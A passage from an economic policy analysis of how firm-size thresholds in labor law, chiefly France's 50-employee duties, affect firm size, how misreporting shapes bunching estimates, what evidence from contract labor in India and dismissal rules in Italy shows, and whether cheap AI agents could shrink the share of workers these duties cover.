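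The band could be narrower still. *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* (Gourio and Roys, 2012) estimates that the French duties amount to a one-time cost of about a year's salary plus a payroll tax of 0.04%. If a firm that needs 100 workers' output spreads the one-time cost over ten years, it would accept an extra cost per agent of at most about 0.3%. Garicano and colleagues have evidence against the cost being mostly one-time. Firms that had 50 or more employees in the previous five years have presumably paid any one-time cost already, yet they also tend to stay at 49.

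On either estimate, the duties cause firms to replace workers with agents only when the agents cost slightly more than the wage, and a fast-falling price would not stay in that narrow band for long. If the cost of having agents do one worker's job halved every year, it would pass through the 4.5% band in a little over three weeks. Different jobs would reach the band at different times, so the replacement caused by the duties would be spread out, with few jobs affected at any given time.

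A weak point in this argument is that wages may fall with the price of agents. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) models an economy in which an AI agent is a perfect substitute for a person with the same knowledge. Once markets settle, that person earns exactly what an agent costs to rent. Firms would then be indifferent between the two, and while that lasted, duties worth 2.3% of the wage could tip the decision. Minimum wages and collective agreements make this indifference less likely because they prevent pay from falling that far. Replacement driven by the law may therefore last longest where wages are most flexible.

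### Bunching can fade while coverage falls

As agents get cheaper but still cost more than workers, larger and larger firms will find it worthwhile to stay at 49 employees, so bunching should grow at first. With F at zero and a fixed amount of work, if agents cost 10% more than workers, firms that need the output of up to 63 workers would stay at 49. The limit rises to 90 workers if agents cost 5% more and to 210 if they cost 3% more. At 2.3% or less, a firm of any size would stay at 49 if agents could do enough of its jobs.

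Once agents cost less than workers, each firm shrinks to the number of people whose jobs agents can't do. The table follows three firms that need the output of 55, 80 and 200 workers, and assumes that agents can do 60% of the jobs in each:

| Cost of an agent compared with a worker | Employees in the three firms | Firms at 49 | Employees with the duties' protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% more | 55, 80, 200 | 0 | 335 of 335 |
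| 10% more | 49, 80, 200 | 1 | 280 of 329 |
| 4% more | 49, 49, 200 | 2 | 200 of 298 |
| 10% less | 22, 32, 80 | 0 | 80 of 134 |

In the last row, the cluster at 49 employees has disappeared, and the share of employees with protection is at its lowest. That loss of protection is due entirely to costs. The end of bunching does mean that the threshold no longer distorts firms' decisions, but the number of covered firms has still fallen from three to one.

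The absence of a cluster of firms just below a threshold is weak evidence about how cheap agents have become, because the duties that begin at the threshold may themselves be cheap. Garicano and colleagues simulated firms over time and found a clear peak at 49 employees when the duties cost 2% of wages, but almost no peak when they cost 0.5%.

AI agents can reduce both the threshold's cost to the economy and its coverage. Economists measure that cost mainly by the output lost when good managers run firms that are too small. A firm that stops at 49 workers instead of 60 produces 15% less. If agents cost exactly as much as workers, the firm can rent 11 agents and lose no output, but its 49 employees still lack the protection of the duties.

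Garicano and colleagues also estimate a smaller loss when firms can substitute ordinary capital for labor, though the effect is modest. With flexible wages, the loss is about 1.3% of GDP when firms can't substitute and about 1.1% when η is 3. With partly inflexible wages, which they consider realistic for France, the loss is 3.4% in the model with labor alone and about 2.5% in the model with capital.

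An assessment that counts only lost output would make a threshold look better as it protects fewer people. How much this distorts the assessment depends on what the protection is worth. Garicano and colleagues found no dip in wages just above the threshold, and they reason that workers who valued the duties highly would accept lower pay at firms subject to them. They acknowledge that this test misses benefits to others, such as lower public health costs when a safety committee prevents accidents.

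### Staff who oversee the agents

The calculations so far assume that agents work without supervision. In the model by Ide and Talamàs, a firm can use agents for routine work and employ a person to help with the problems they can't solve. If an agent solves a share z of its problems alone, and each request for help takes up a fraction h of the time an agent spends on a problem, one person can support this many agents:

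1 / [h(1 − z)]

If agents spend an hour on each problem and solve 80% of them, and a person needs six minutes for each of the rest, then h is 0.1 and one person can support 50 agents. If the agents solve 95%, one person can support 200.

Oversight adds to the cost of using agents. If a firm needs one overseer for every 20 agents and pays overseers the same as other workers, each agent costs an extra 5% of a wage on top of its rent. That is more than the 4.5% that a firm with 100 workers' worth of output would pay to avoid the duties. Such a firm would therefore not use agents whose rent equals a worker's wage, even to stay below the threshold.

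Overseers also count as employees, so they set a minimum headcount for a firm that uses agents, but that minimum is low. With one overseer for every 50 agents, a firm could run 2,450 agents with only 49 employees.

Theorists disagree about whether the number of agents per person can keep rising. In the formula above, it grows without limit as agents learn to solve every problem. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) argues that some decisions will always take a manager's time. If each team member needs at least 2% of a manager's time, no manager can lead more than 50 people, however good the AI tools are. If the same limit applied to agents, a firm's staff would grow in proportion to its agents, and any firm that became large enough would cross the threshold again. But Farach assumed this minimum instead of measuring it, and his model is about managers of human teams. He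 writes that the supervision of AI agents needs a separate test.

Firms may also need more supervisors for a while. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) finds that, under some conditions, the number of workers per manager first falls and then rises as AI improves. While that number is falling, a firm could stay above a threshold longer than a calculation based on today's best agents would suggest.

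*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a reason to doubt these models' assumption that firms pay for as much oversight as their work requires. Automating a task keeps getting cheaper, but checking the result still takes time and scarce experts, so firms have an incentive to use agents whose work nobody has verified. If they do, headcounts would fall further than the formula predicts, and the risk to customers would rise. A drafter should not count on oversight staff to keep firms above a threshold unless another rule requires that oversight.

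### Large firms, new firms and the price of agents

The break-even calculation assumes that every firm pays the same price per agent. This is reasonable for general-purpose agents that firms rent by use, but less reasonable for systems that each firm must pay to adapt. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) estimates when computer-vision systems are worth adopting. If each firm had to deploy its own system, more than 99.99% of firms would not automate at all, because most are too small to recover the cost. If one system could serve a whole industry group, 10.6% of the groups would adopt partial automation, mostly at high intensity.

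Where AI agents are expensive to set up, large firms will replace staff first. Rules with high thresholds, such as the EU's reporting rules at 1,000 employees, could then stop covering some firms before rules with thresholds of 15 or 50 do. Shared systems would let small firms replace staff with much less delay.

The model by Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen also assumes that a manager's attention limits the size of a firm. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, distinguish two ways AI can improve. If agents get better at their tasks but the mix of people and agents stays the same, firms produce more at the same size. If agents get better at coordinating with one another, larger firms become more efficient. "Size" in this model means people and agents together, so a firm can grow while its headcount falls. For example, a firm that goes from 70 employees and 30 agents to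 40 employees and 110 agents has grown from 100 members to 150.

Other papers differ on which firm sizes will become common. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes a tendency toward large firms, partly because a firm can copy an improvement in one agent to all the others. *The Headless Firm* (2026) predicts that the size distribution will split, depending on how quickly knowledge in a field goes out of date. Either change would make bunching harder to measure. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen calculate the expected number of firms at each size from a pattern in which the number declines smoothly as size increases. If AI changes that pattern, a dip or a bulge near 50 employees may not be caused by the law.

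Coverage can also fall without any firm reducing its staff. In a numerical example by Imas and colleagues, better coordination makes firms that consist only of agents cheaper than firms that consist only of people. The human firms close, and the number of employed specialists drops from twelve to zero at once. In another of their examples, by contrast, a mixed firm gradually replaces its specialists as agents get better at their tasks, until none are left. When the human firms close, no manager has chosen between a fiftieth employee and an agent. Headcount data from surviving firms would not show the loss, because the covered firms have closed and their replacements never had enough employees for the duties to apply.

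## Reading the clusters of firms just below employee thresholds

The estimate that the French duties at 50 employees work like a 2.3% tax on labor is based on the sizes that firms reported to the tax office, where unusually many firms reported exactly 49 employees. Economists who have studied the same records disagree about whether the threshold costs France 3.4% of GDP or almost nothing, and about whether the firms at 49 really have 49 employees. Most of the disagreement comes from choices that a reader can check in any bunching study: where the firm sizes come from, who counts as an employee, how many firms the researchers would expect at each size without the threshold, and how they know that firms changed their workforce and not only their paperwork.

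### From a cluster to a cost

Gourio and Roys added up yearly counts of French firms from 1994 to 2000 and found 9,916 with 49 employees, 4,140 with 50 and 3,097 with 51. A drop this sharp shows that the threshold matters to employers, but not how much it costs them. To estimate the cost, economists need to compare these counts with the number of firms they would expect at each size if the threshold didn't exist.

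Garicano and colleagues used tax data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007, about 2.2 million firms a year. Their main estimates cover manufacturers with 10 to 1,000 employees in 2000. A firm's size in these data is its average employer-declared headcount on the last day of each quarter. A part-timer therefore counts as one employee, whereas most of the labor-law duties depend on full-time equivalents.

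The comparison distribution is assumed to follow a power law, in which the number of firms falls by the same percentage each time firm size doubles. The estimates imply roughly 70% fewer firms with 40 employees than with 20, and 70% fewer with 80 than with 40. French firms follow this pattern up to about 45 employees and again from 59, but the estimates imply about 9% fewer firms at every size above 59 than the pattern among the smaller firms would predict.

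Garicano and colleagues attribute this lasting shortfall to a cost that rises with each worker. In their model, a fixed cost would create a peak at 49 workers and a gap after it, but no shortfall among much larger firms. The 2.3% estimate therefore depends mainly on firms well above the threshold, and much less on the peak.

The tax rate estimated from the shortfall depends on how fast extra workers are assumed to become less productive as a firm grows. Under other assumptions from the economic literature, the rate could be anywhere from 0.7% to 5.9%. It also differs by industry, from 0.8% in business services to 3.5% in transport. The main estimate implies that the duties cost a firm with 59 workers €13,863 a year. Company accounts support this estimate, showing a profit difference of €13,521 between firms with 49 and 59 workers if capital costs 15% a year.

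Firms with 49 employees also seem to find ways to get work done without hiring. Yearly hours per worker are about 3.6% higher just below 50 employees, at 1,710 instead of the expected 1,650, even though France's 35-hour week limits overtime. Investment per worker spikes at the same point, as it would if firms were buying machines to avoid hiring. *Size-based regulations and firm growth* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2017), a summary of the research, adds that firms employ a larger share of skilled workers and split into several legal entities. Splitting can't explain the whole pattern, because the break at 50 also appears among firms that belong to no group.

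### What the 3.4% of GDP consists of

Garicano and colleagues put the loss from the duties at 1.3% of GDP if wages are flexible. Almost all of this is the money and time firms spend complying, which the calculation treats as waste. Only 0.02% of GDP comes from having too many workers in less productive firms. They acknowledge in their 2017 summary that some of the spending may not be waste, since it includes the budget of the works council, an elected staff committee that firms with 50 employees had to set up at the time. If none of the spending is waste, the loss is 0.02% of GDP.

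The 3.4% figure applies when wages are partly rigid. The duties reduce large firms' demand for workers, which would normally push wages down until other firms hired the affected workers. Garicano and colleagues assume that French wages fall only 70% as far as that would require. They chose 70% to match the difference between France and the US in structural unemployment, the part that remains even when the economy is doing well. Under this assumption, about 140,000 jobs disappear, and most of the additional loss comes from unemployment.

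Applying the 3.4% figure to another country therefore assumes that wages there adjust as little as they do in France. The same duties would do much less damage where pay adjusts easily.

Gourio and Roys find smaller effects, estimating that removing the threshold would raise output by 0.27% if the number of firms stayed the same and by only 0.02–0.03% if it could adjust. They also treat most of the cost as a one-time expense of learning the rules. Overall, 2.4 times as many firms have 49 employees as have 50, but the ratio is only 1.47 among firms that once had more than 55, which makes sense if these firms have already paid most of the cost. Treating the cost this way does little to explain the smaller effects, however, because their estimated tax is well below the other team's even when they leave the one-time cost out of the model.

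They think the power law explains part of the gap. It fits very small and very large firms badly even in countries without such a threshold, so some of the shortfall above 59 that the model attributes to a tax may only reflect this poor fit. They fit their own model to the number of firms with 40 to 59 employees, where the threshold's effect is easiest to see. This makes it less vulnerable to errors about large firms, but more dependent on correct assumptions about how firms grow from year to year.

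Gourio and Roys also object to the assumption, in a 2013 draft, that wages are completely rigid. Studies of payroll taxes usually find that workers bear the cost through lower pay, which limits job losses. The later assumption of 70% wage adjustment partly answers this objection. The two teams largely agree on the loss from having workers in the wrong firms, and disagree mostly about how to count compliance costs and how far wages fall.

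### Do the firms at 49 have 49 employees?

Both teams rely on the number of employees that employers reported on their tax returns. French employers also report every employee to the social security system, which uses the information to calculate pensions and other benefits. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, used these records to calculate the number each employer should have reported on its tax returns from 2002 to 2015. The peak at 49 employees disappears in the recalculated numbers.

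Many of the differences between the two records are probably innocent. Only 10–20% of firms with 30 to 70 employees declared exactly the rebuilt number, and even far from the threshold about half declared too few. But the share that declared too few rises to about 70% around 50 employees. The errors also follow a telling pattern:

| Actual employees | Error that becomes unusually common | Declared employees |
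|---|---|---|
| 50 | One too few | 49 |
| 51 | Two too few | 49 |
| 52 | Three too few | 49 |

This continues beyond 70 employees. If the social security records were merely inaccurate, there should be a matching surge of firms that have 48 employees in those records and declare 49, but Askenazy and colleagues found none.

A false headcount on the tax return carries little risk because the tax office generally doesn't use it to calculate taxes. One local tax introduced in 2010 does depend on headcount, but the fine is only €200 per missing worker. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) report in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* that false social security filings can lead to heavy fines.

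The false declared size is useful because it is often the only number outsiders can see. A trade union looking for firms that should have a works council can find the declared size online, but it can't see the payroll. Among single-site firms, the share with a works council jumps from about 25% to 60% when the declared size reaches 50. There is no such jump at 50 actual full-time equivalents, the measure the law uses. More than half of the firms with about 70 full-time equivalents had not reported a works council election.

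Employees who challenge their employer's headcount may wait years for an answer. In one case, workers claimed profit-sharing payments for 2005. The works council's auditor calculated that the firm had 50.31 workers in November 2004, while the employer's auditor calculated 49.98. The workers sued in 2009, and France's highest civil court accepted the higher number in 2017.

#### The reply from Garicano and colleagues

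In their 2016 paper, Garicano and colleagues doubt that misreporting could explain much. They argue that workers are harder to hide than revenue, since each one has a contract and rights to health care and a pension. They also point out that the state employed 2,190 inspectors in 2009, about one for every 100 firms with ten or more employees. These arguments are convincing against the idea that employers hide workers from the state, but Askenazy and colleagues describe employers who register every worker properly and then write a lower total on a form that nobody checks.

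Another part of the reply is that firms just below 50 workers also have longer hours and higher investment per worker, which they have no reason to misreport. However, an employer who underreports only the number of workers inflates any per-worker figure that researchers calculate from it. A firm with 52 workers that invests €520,000 is investing €10,000 per worker, but if it declares 49 workers, it appears to invest €10,612 per worker. Hours per worker would rise in the same way if researchers used the declared headcount.

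In the most substantial part of their reply, Garicano and colleagues tried the social security data themselves. They still saw a drop at 50, though a less clear one, and their estimate of the tax barely changed because it depends on the shortfall among larger firms. They preferred the tax data partly because the official series of full-time equivalents leaves out almost a quarter of jobs. Askenazy and colleagues put those jobs back and still found a smooth distribution around 50. The evidence against the peak is therefore strong, but the two teams still disagree about whether the social security data show a drop at 50.

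#### What crossing the threshold costs

Askenazy and colleagues infer that the duties cost employers something, since employers would otherwise have little reason to declare false numbers to avoid them. Firms that declare 40 to 49 employees earn about €6,400 in profit per employee, compared with €5,300 for firms that declare 50 or more. For a firm with 50 employees, the difference is about €55,000 a year.

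They attribute about €40,000 of the difference in profit to works councils and profit-sharing, but this total seems to contain an error. They put the works council's budget, 0.2% of the wage bill, at €29,000. With average pay of about €29,000, 50 employees earn €1.45 million, and 0.2% of that is €2,900. The corrected total is about €30,000, which explains just over half of the difference.

Much of that money goes to employees, so it is a loss to the owners but not necessarily to the economy. Value added per worker shows no change at the threshold.

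### Combining both records

Moreau (2019), in *Inferring Capital-Labor Substitution from Firm-level Distortions*, matched the two records firm by firm. He built the comparison distribution by fitting a flexible curve to the number of firms at sizes away from the threshold and extending it across the affected range. This avoids assuming a power law, but the result depends on where he sets the start and end of that range.

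After accounting for evasion, he finds 20–25% less bunching than appears in the tax declarations, which would make most of the cluster real. But elsewhere in the same paper he writes that evasion drives most of the visible response, and the share of firms at 49 employees is about 1.9 times as high in the tax declarations as in the social security records. These statements are hard to reconcile, and Askenazy and colleagues see no peak in the social security records at all. The real part of the cluster could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 80%.

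Moreau also estimates how readily firms replace workers with machines. The spike in investment per worker largely disappears when he uses the number of workers in the social security records. He concludes that the elasticity of substitution within firms is about 0.1, ranging from 0.04 in retail to 0.21 in wholesale trade. At 0.1, a firm uses only about 1% more machines per worker when the cost of labor rises 10% relative to that of machines.

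The true elasticity of substitution could be higher than Moreau's estimate for two reasons. First, he estimates that 89% of the firms that should respond to the threshold don't adjust, perhaps because they can't control their staff numbers precisely, and a slow response can look like an inability to substitute. Second, his estimate covers only existing firms. He finds an elasticity of about 0.3 across the whole economy, because business can move from firms that use many workers to firms that use few. New firms with different technology could raise it further.

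### Italy and the United States

A threshold can slow growth without leaving a visible cluster. Italy applies stricter dismissal rules to firms with more than 15 employees. Two studies of Italian data cited by Garicano and colleagues, Schivardi and Torrini (2008) and Boeri and Jimeno (2005), found that firms grew more slowly just below the threshold but that the distribution of firm sizes changed relatively little. Possible reasons include uneven enforcement and errors in the employment data. An analyst who looked only for a peak at 15 could wrongly conclude that the rules had no effect.

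In the US, Garicano and colleagues found no bulge of firms just below 50 employees. They made the comparison before the health insurance mandate began to penalize firms with 50 to 99 employees in 2016, but long after the family leave requirement took effect at 50 employees in 1993. The leave requirement alone therefore seems to have cost firms too little, or been too little known, to produce visible bunching.

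The insurance mandate creates a much larger notch for some firms. At its original rates, an employer that offered no coverage could owe $2,000 a year for each full-time employee after the first 30, or $42,000 with 51 full-time employees. Garicano and colleagues estimate that all the French duties together cost a firm about €6,700 when it reaches 50. If the American firm replaced two employees with AI agents to get down to 49, it could save up to $21,000 a year for each job, which would make even fairly expensive agents worthwhile.

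The incentive is much weaker for a firm that already offers affordable coverage, because it owes no penalty. A firm can stay below the threshold of 50 full-time equivalents more reliably by using agents than by replacing full-time staff with part-timers, because part-timers' hours count toward the threshold. The French results are therefore a poor guide to how strongly American firms without health coverage will respond.

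### Growth that never happens

A firm that decides not to grow this year starts next year from a smaller base. Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju (2026), in *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers*, argue that this missed growth builds up over time and reduces the number of firms far above a threshold.

In a simple version of their model, 10% of small firms cross a threshold each year and 10% of large firms shrink back below it. In the long run, half of all firms are above it. If the threshold deters one in five of the firms that would have crossed, only 8% cross each year, and the share of large firms eventually falls to 44%. A study of the firms just below the threshold would miss most of that loss.

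Jysmä and colleagues tested the idea on a Finnish rule that ended in 2010. Firms paid a payroll tax rate about 2.5 percentage points higher if their yearly capital depreciation (the accounting loss in value of assets such as machines) was above €50,500. The researchers estimate that the rule reduced the number of firms above the limit by 18%, and that the shortfall extended to firms at more than eight times the limit. Affected firms had about 10% less employment, capital and value added. The distribution of firms predicted from data before the repeal closely matched the actual distribution after it.

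A standard before-and-after comparison of firms above and below the limit found almost no effect. But the supposedly unaffected comparison group included firms that had stayed small because of the rule, which were among those it harmed most.

Deterred growth could also explain the missing large firms in France. In the model, it lowers the number of firms by the same percentage at every size above the threshold, the pattern that Garicano and colleagues interpreted as a cost per worker. But this explanation requires firms near the threshold to actually grow more slowly, and the French evidence for that is weak. Garicano and colleagues found that 12% of firms with 49 employees stayed at exactly that size for two years, compared with 4% of firms with 47. Askenazy and colleagues found the same stagnation in declared sizes, but not in the social security records. Firms that declared 49 employees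 added as many actual workers the following year as firms that declared slightly more.

The same problem affects research on innovation. According to Askenazy and colleagues, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2021) argue that firms just below 50 employees may avoid innovations that would make them grow. That would do serious long-term harm, but their study takes firm sizes only from tax declarations. A firm that innovated, grew to 55 employees and declared 49 would be wrongly counted as below the threshold. Garicano and colleagues mention that a threshold could instead encourage radical innovation, because a small improvement would take a firm only just past it.

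Each of the main patterns in a bunching study has at least one rival explanation that a reader can look into:

| Pattern | Possible effect of the threshold | Rival explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak just below the threshold | Firms stop hiring | Employers declare too few workers | Count workers in payroll records |
| Fewer large firms than expected | Duties cost more with each worker, or deterred growth builds up | The comparison distribution fits badly | Try other distributions, and countries without the threshold |
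| High investment per worker | Firms replace workers with machines | The declared number of workers is too low | Divide by the number in payroll records |
| Many firms keep the same size for years | Firms avoid growing | Employers repeat the same false number | Follow actual workers over time |

### What the results can predict for AI

Moreau's elasticity of 0.1 comes from data for 2000 to 2007, so it describes older machines, not agents that can do a whole job. The French duties also changed the cost of labor by only a few percent, so firms' small response is weak evidence of what they would do if agents cost half as much as workers. At an elasticity as low as 0.1, cheaper agents would usually raise a firm's headcount, so anyone forecasting that AI will push firms below employee thresholds needs evidence that agents differ from older machines.

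The French estimates are also based on rules that have since changed. Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah (2025) report in *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l’approche des seuils d’effectif* that the 2019 PACTE law altered the thresholds to soften their effects. Many duties now apply only after a five-year wait, so a firm has less reason to buy agents just to avoid a fiftieth employee.

A French firm with 52 workers could get down to 49 by renting AI agents to do three of the jobs, but falsely reporting 49 on its tax return has been cheaper and has often been enough to avoid a works council. Where enforcement is this weak, firms have little reason to use AI to stay below a threshold, though they may still use it to save money.

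Better enforcement could change that. Askenazy and colleagues suggest that the authorities monitor firm sizes with reliable sources such as social security records. Firms could then no longer stay exempt by making false declarations and would have to keep their actual workforce below 50. AI agents would let them do so lawfully without turning down work. A government that starts checking headcounts properly should therefore expect some firms to switch from misreporting their headcount to lawfully keeping it below the threshold.

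Misreporting could also make AI's effect look larger than it is. If firms with 52 workers declare 49, their revenue and software spending per employee will look unusually high, just as investment per worker did in the French tax data. An analyst could mistake this for evidence that firms are using AI to stay below the threshold. Dividing by the headcount in payroll records instead would show whether the jobs had really gone.

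## Using evidence on contract workers and machines, which are not counted

Long before AI agents existed, firms could get more work done without taking on employees by bringing in people through a staffing company, buying machines, or moving part of the staff into a second company. Economists have studied how firms behave when a labor law doesn't count these additions, and courts and lawmakers have had decades to respond. The most detailed evidence comes from India.

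### India's rule on dismissals

A 1976 amendment to India's Industrial Disputes Act required manufacturing plants with more than 300 workers to get the government's permission before dismissing workers or closing. The threshold fell to 100 in 1982. Employers who ignore the rule risk a substantial fine and prison. Bertrand, Hsieh and Tsivanidis (2025), in *Contract Labor and Establishment Growth in India*, note that severance pay is low by international standards, so most of the burden probably comes from needing permission.

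The rule protects only permanent workers, whom the plant employs directly. A plant can send contract workers back to the staffing company without anyone's permission. A 1970 law allowed the government to ban contract workers from a plant's core tasks but did not say whether the plant would then have to make them permanent, so having a large contract workforce was risky. In 2001, in a case between the Steel Authority of India and a dockworkers' union, the Supreme Court ruled that plants did not automatically have to make these workers permanent.

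Contract workers then became much more common at large plants. Between 2000 and 2015, their share of non-managerial jobs rose from 21% to 40% at plants with more than 100 workers, but only from 14% to 17% at plants with fewer than 50.

#### How large plants changed

Bertrand and colleagues used the government's yearly survey of formal factories to test whether the ruling caused this change and to study the effects. Large plants' use of contract workers grew faster after 2001, and large plants got bigger. By 2013, manufacturing plants at the 90th and 95th percentiles of size had about 55% more workers than plants at those percentiles had in 1998. Service businesses, which don't need permission for dismissals, showed no comparable change.

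Next, they compared districts by how close each was to staffing companies in 1990, well before the ruling. Where access was twice as high, average plant employment grew by an extra 3–4% after 2001. Value added per worker also fell more in these districts, though that estimate is imprecise.

Finally, they compared the same plant in years with and without contract workers. In years with contract workers, it had about 45% more workers in total and 19% less value added per worker, which together imply about 17% more total value added. It was also slightly more likely to launch a new product. This comparison probably overstates the effect of contract workers, because a plant that wins a big order may bring them in to fill it.

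The economy can gain even when value added per worker drops, as it did here. Large plants had stopped hiring while another worker would still have added a lot of output. Once these plants could hire more freely, workers moved to them from smaller plants where they had produced less. Using a model of the whole sector, Bertrand and colleagues estimate that easier access to contract labor gave Indian manufacturing a one-time productivity gain of 7.3%. Large plants innovated more, but new firms facing stronger competition innovated less, so long-run growth hardly changed.

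Indian plants used contract workers mostly to grow beyond 100 workers, not to stay below that number. Their case shows how a duty can lose much of its effect in firms it still covers. Similarly, a firm with 300 employees and 1,000 AI agents would owe its duties to only 300 people, however much of the work the agents did.

#### What workers lost

At large plants, the share of workers protected against dismissal fell from 79% to 60%. The number of protected workers may not have fallen, because the plants grew. For example, a plant that grew from 100 workers to 155 while its share of contract workers rose from 21% to 40% would have gone from 79 protected workers to 93.

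Contract workers earned about 25% less than permanent workers, although they often did the same jobs. In 2000, the gap ranged from about 10% at plants with ten workers to 65% at plants with 1,000. According to Bertrand and colleagues' summary, Kapoor and Krishnapriya (2017), in *Informality in the formal sector*, argue that firms use contract workers not only because of rigid laws and lower wages but also to weaken the bargaining power of regular workers. Permanent workers' pay at large plants did fall relative to pay at small plants after 2001. AI agents could weaken employees' bargaining power in the same way, even at firms that stay well above every threshold.

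For many people, however, formal contract work was better than the alternatives. Daily-wage work and informal contract work, the most common arrangements in Indian manufacturing, pay less. About 32% of formal contract workers moved into permanent jobs within a year, a higher rate than from any other kind of work. Bertrand and colleagues estimate that the growth of contract labor raised lifetime well-being by 8% for people with less than ten years of schooling and by 18% for those with more than twelve. Their calculation holds permanent workers' pay constant, though, so it leaves out any loss from weaker bargaining power.

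### Why temporary demand matters

Hiring a worker who is hard to dismiss is particularly risky when extra demand may not last. Chaurey (2014), in *Labor Regulations and Contract Labor Use*, tested this using rainfall in India. Good rains raise harvests and household spending, so factories sell more, but perhaps only for a year. Using data for 1998 to 2008, he compared factories in states that had made dismissal law stricter with factories in states that had left it roughly neutral.

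When rainfall went from normal to high, factories in the stricter states added about three more contract workers than those in neutral states. This is a sizable difference, since the average factory in the stricter states had 27 contract workers. Hiring of permanent workers did not differ. The extra contract hiring appeared only at factories with 50 or more permanent workers, the size at which the dismissal rules begin. The estimates by size are fairly imprecise, but they fit the pattern the law would produce.

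AI agents would suit the same temporary orders, because a firm can stop using them at any time. A strict dismissal rule could make them attractive even at a high price. In the model by Bertrand and colleagues, dismissing a permanent worker costs about 6.9 times the wage. If a plant has a 5% chance each year of having to do so, the rule adds about 35% to the expected cost of a worker. The French duties that begin at 50 employees add an estimated 2.3%. The risk that a law leads firms to replace staff with AI agents is therefore a much bigger concern for duties that make dismissal difficult than for duties to report or consult.

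### Loosening the law did not reverse the change

Indian lawmakers eventually responded by relaxing the rules on permanent workers. In 2014, Rajasthan raised the threshold at which plants need permission to dismiss workers from 100 workers to 300. Twelve more states followed, and a national code with the same threshold came into force in 2025. If plants used contract workers mainly to avoid the permission rule, those with 100 to 299 workers should have gone back to hiring permanent staff.

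*The Persistence of Contract Labour* (Singh and Soundararajan, 2026), a preliminary draft, compares states that raised the threshold with states that had not. It detects no increase in permanent jobs and no decline in the contract share, even at the plants the change newly exempted, though the estimates are too noisy to rule out a small shift. A separate reform in 2016 let clothing manufacturers hire staff directly on fixed-term contracts, and it didn't reduce contract labor either. Contract workers now hold more than 40% of manufacturing jobs.

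One explanation is that staffing companies have become useful for other reasons, since they now recruit and train workers, run payrolls and handle legal paperwork. According to the industry's federation, they supplied 1.56 million formal contract workers in 2013 and 6.83 million in 2025. Contract workers may also still be cheaper, although Singh and Soundararajan find that the wage gap has narrowed considerably, except at plants with more than 300 workers.

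Legislators might get a similar result if they raised an employee threshold after firms had reorganized their work around AI agents. By then, the firms would have systems, suppliers and managers suited to agents, and their original reason for avoiding employees might no longer matter much.

Stricter rules on contract labor also have drawbacks. Soundararajan (2018), who studied an outright ban in one Indian state, notes that such restrictions can raise labor costs and change firms' mix of inputs. Chaurey, Chiplunkar and Soundararajan find that stricter regulation leads formal firms to hire fewer contract workers off the books but pushes other firms out of the formal economy, which lowers productivity, wages and welfare overall.

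### Machines and dismissal rules in Italy

Until 1990, Italian firms with fewer than 15 employees faced no penalty for unfair dismissals, while larger ones had to take the worker back and pay the lost wages. A reform that year made small firms pay 2.5 to six months' wages and left the rules for larger firms unchanged. Cingano, Leonardi and colleagues (2015), in *Employment Protection Legislation, Capital Investment and Access to Credit*, used the reform to test whether dismissal costs lead firms to invest in capital such as machines. They followed 6,656 firms with 10 to 20 employees from 1986 to 1994, and compared those with up to 15 employees with the larger ones.

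| Outcome | Change in small firms relative to larger ones |
|---|---|
| Capital, at a given number of employees | About 5% more |
| Productivity of labor and capital combined | About 3% less |
| Value added | No clear change |
| Yearly changes in the number of jobs | No clear change |

Capital rose by about 9% among firms with the least capital and barely changed among those with the most. The researchers found no such increase when they tested 1988 and 1992 as false reform dates. They took headcounts from social security records, so the result does not have the weakness of French figures on investment per worker near 50 employees.

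The small firms did not shrink, which suggests they were not replacing people with machines. Cingano and colleagues suggest instead that dismissal costs made workers stay longer, and that experienced workers who know a firm's equipment make further investment in it more worthwhile. In data from two provinces, the share of long-serving workers in small firms rose after the reform. If this explanation is right, the machines complemented the workers, and the Italian result is weak evidence about agents that can do a whole job.

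Stricter employment protection does not always go with more capital. Cingano and colleagues cite a US study that found increases in capital of a similar size, but also European studies that found decreases. They think moderate protection encourages investment, while very strict protection discourages it because firms have to keep unproductive workers.

Italy's reform extended a lighter version of the duty to firms below the threshold, without trying to count machines. This gave employees of small firms some protection but slightly lowered productivity. Governments could also use this approach for duties that lose coverage because of AI. *Identifying the Effects of Firing Restrictions through Size-Contingent Differences in Regulation*, by Schivardi and Torrini, finds that a firm's chance of growing was only about two percentage points lower near the threshold. Workers above the threshold could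 lose in other ways. *Employment Protection, Temporary Contracts and Firm-Provided Training* (Sulis, 2018) finds that the number of workers receiving training fell by 16–20% there.

#### Robots

Industrial robots resemble AI agents more closely than general machinery does, because manufacturers design them to do tasks that people would otherwise do. Presidente (2017), in *Labor Services At Will*, compared 18 sectors in 14 countries and found that stricter dismissal law was associated with more investment in robots, especially in sectors where business conditions change a lot. He argues that a firm can leave a robot idle in a bad year but has to keep paying an employee it can't dismiss. Because he compared countries, his results do not show what happens at an employee threshold.

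By contrast, data from 19 Western countries for 2006 to 2016 show fewer robots where employment protection was stricter. Dismissal costs may make any large investment riskier, because a firm can't easily cut staff if the investment fails. That risk should matter less for AI agents rented by use, because the firm can cancel them without losing the price of a machine. Traverso and Zaninotto also report that among about 10,450 Italian firms, those that invested in automation made more use of flexible, non-standard work contracts. Firms may therefore use agents and agency workers together, and a reviewer who looks at only one could miss part of the loss of coverage.

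### Splitting a firm, and how the law responded

An owner can also try to stay below a threshold by dividing a business into several companies. Splitting does not increase output by itself, though it may let the owner accept orders that would otherwise require crossing the threshold. Employees lose any protection that applies only to companies larger than their new one. Research on France found more split firms near 50 employees. In India, where the dismissal threshold applies to each plant, splitting does not seem to explain the results, because Bertrand and colleagues found almost the same pattern among firms with only one plant.

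Lawmakers and courts have responded by counting people across company boundaries, in three main ways:

- **Common ownership.** The US health insurance mandate adds up the staff of companies with the same owner, and the EU's definitions of small firms do much the same.
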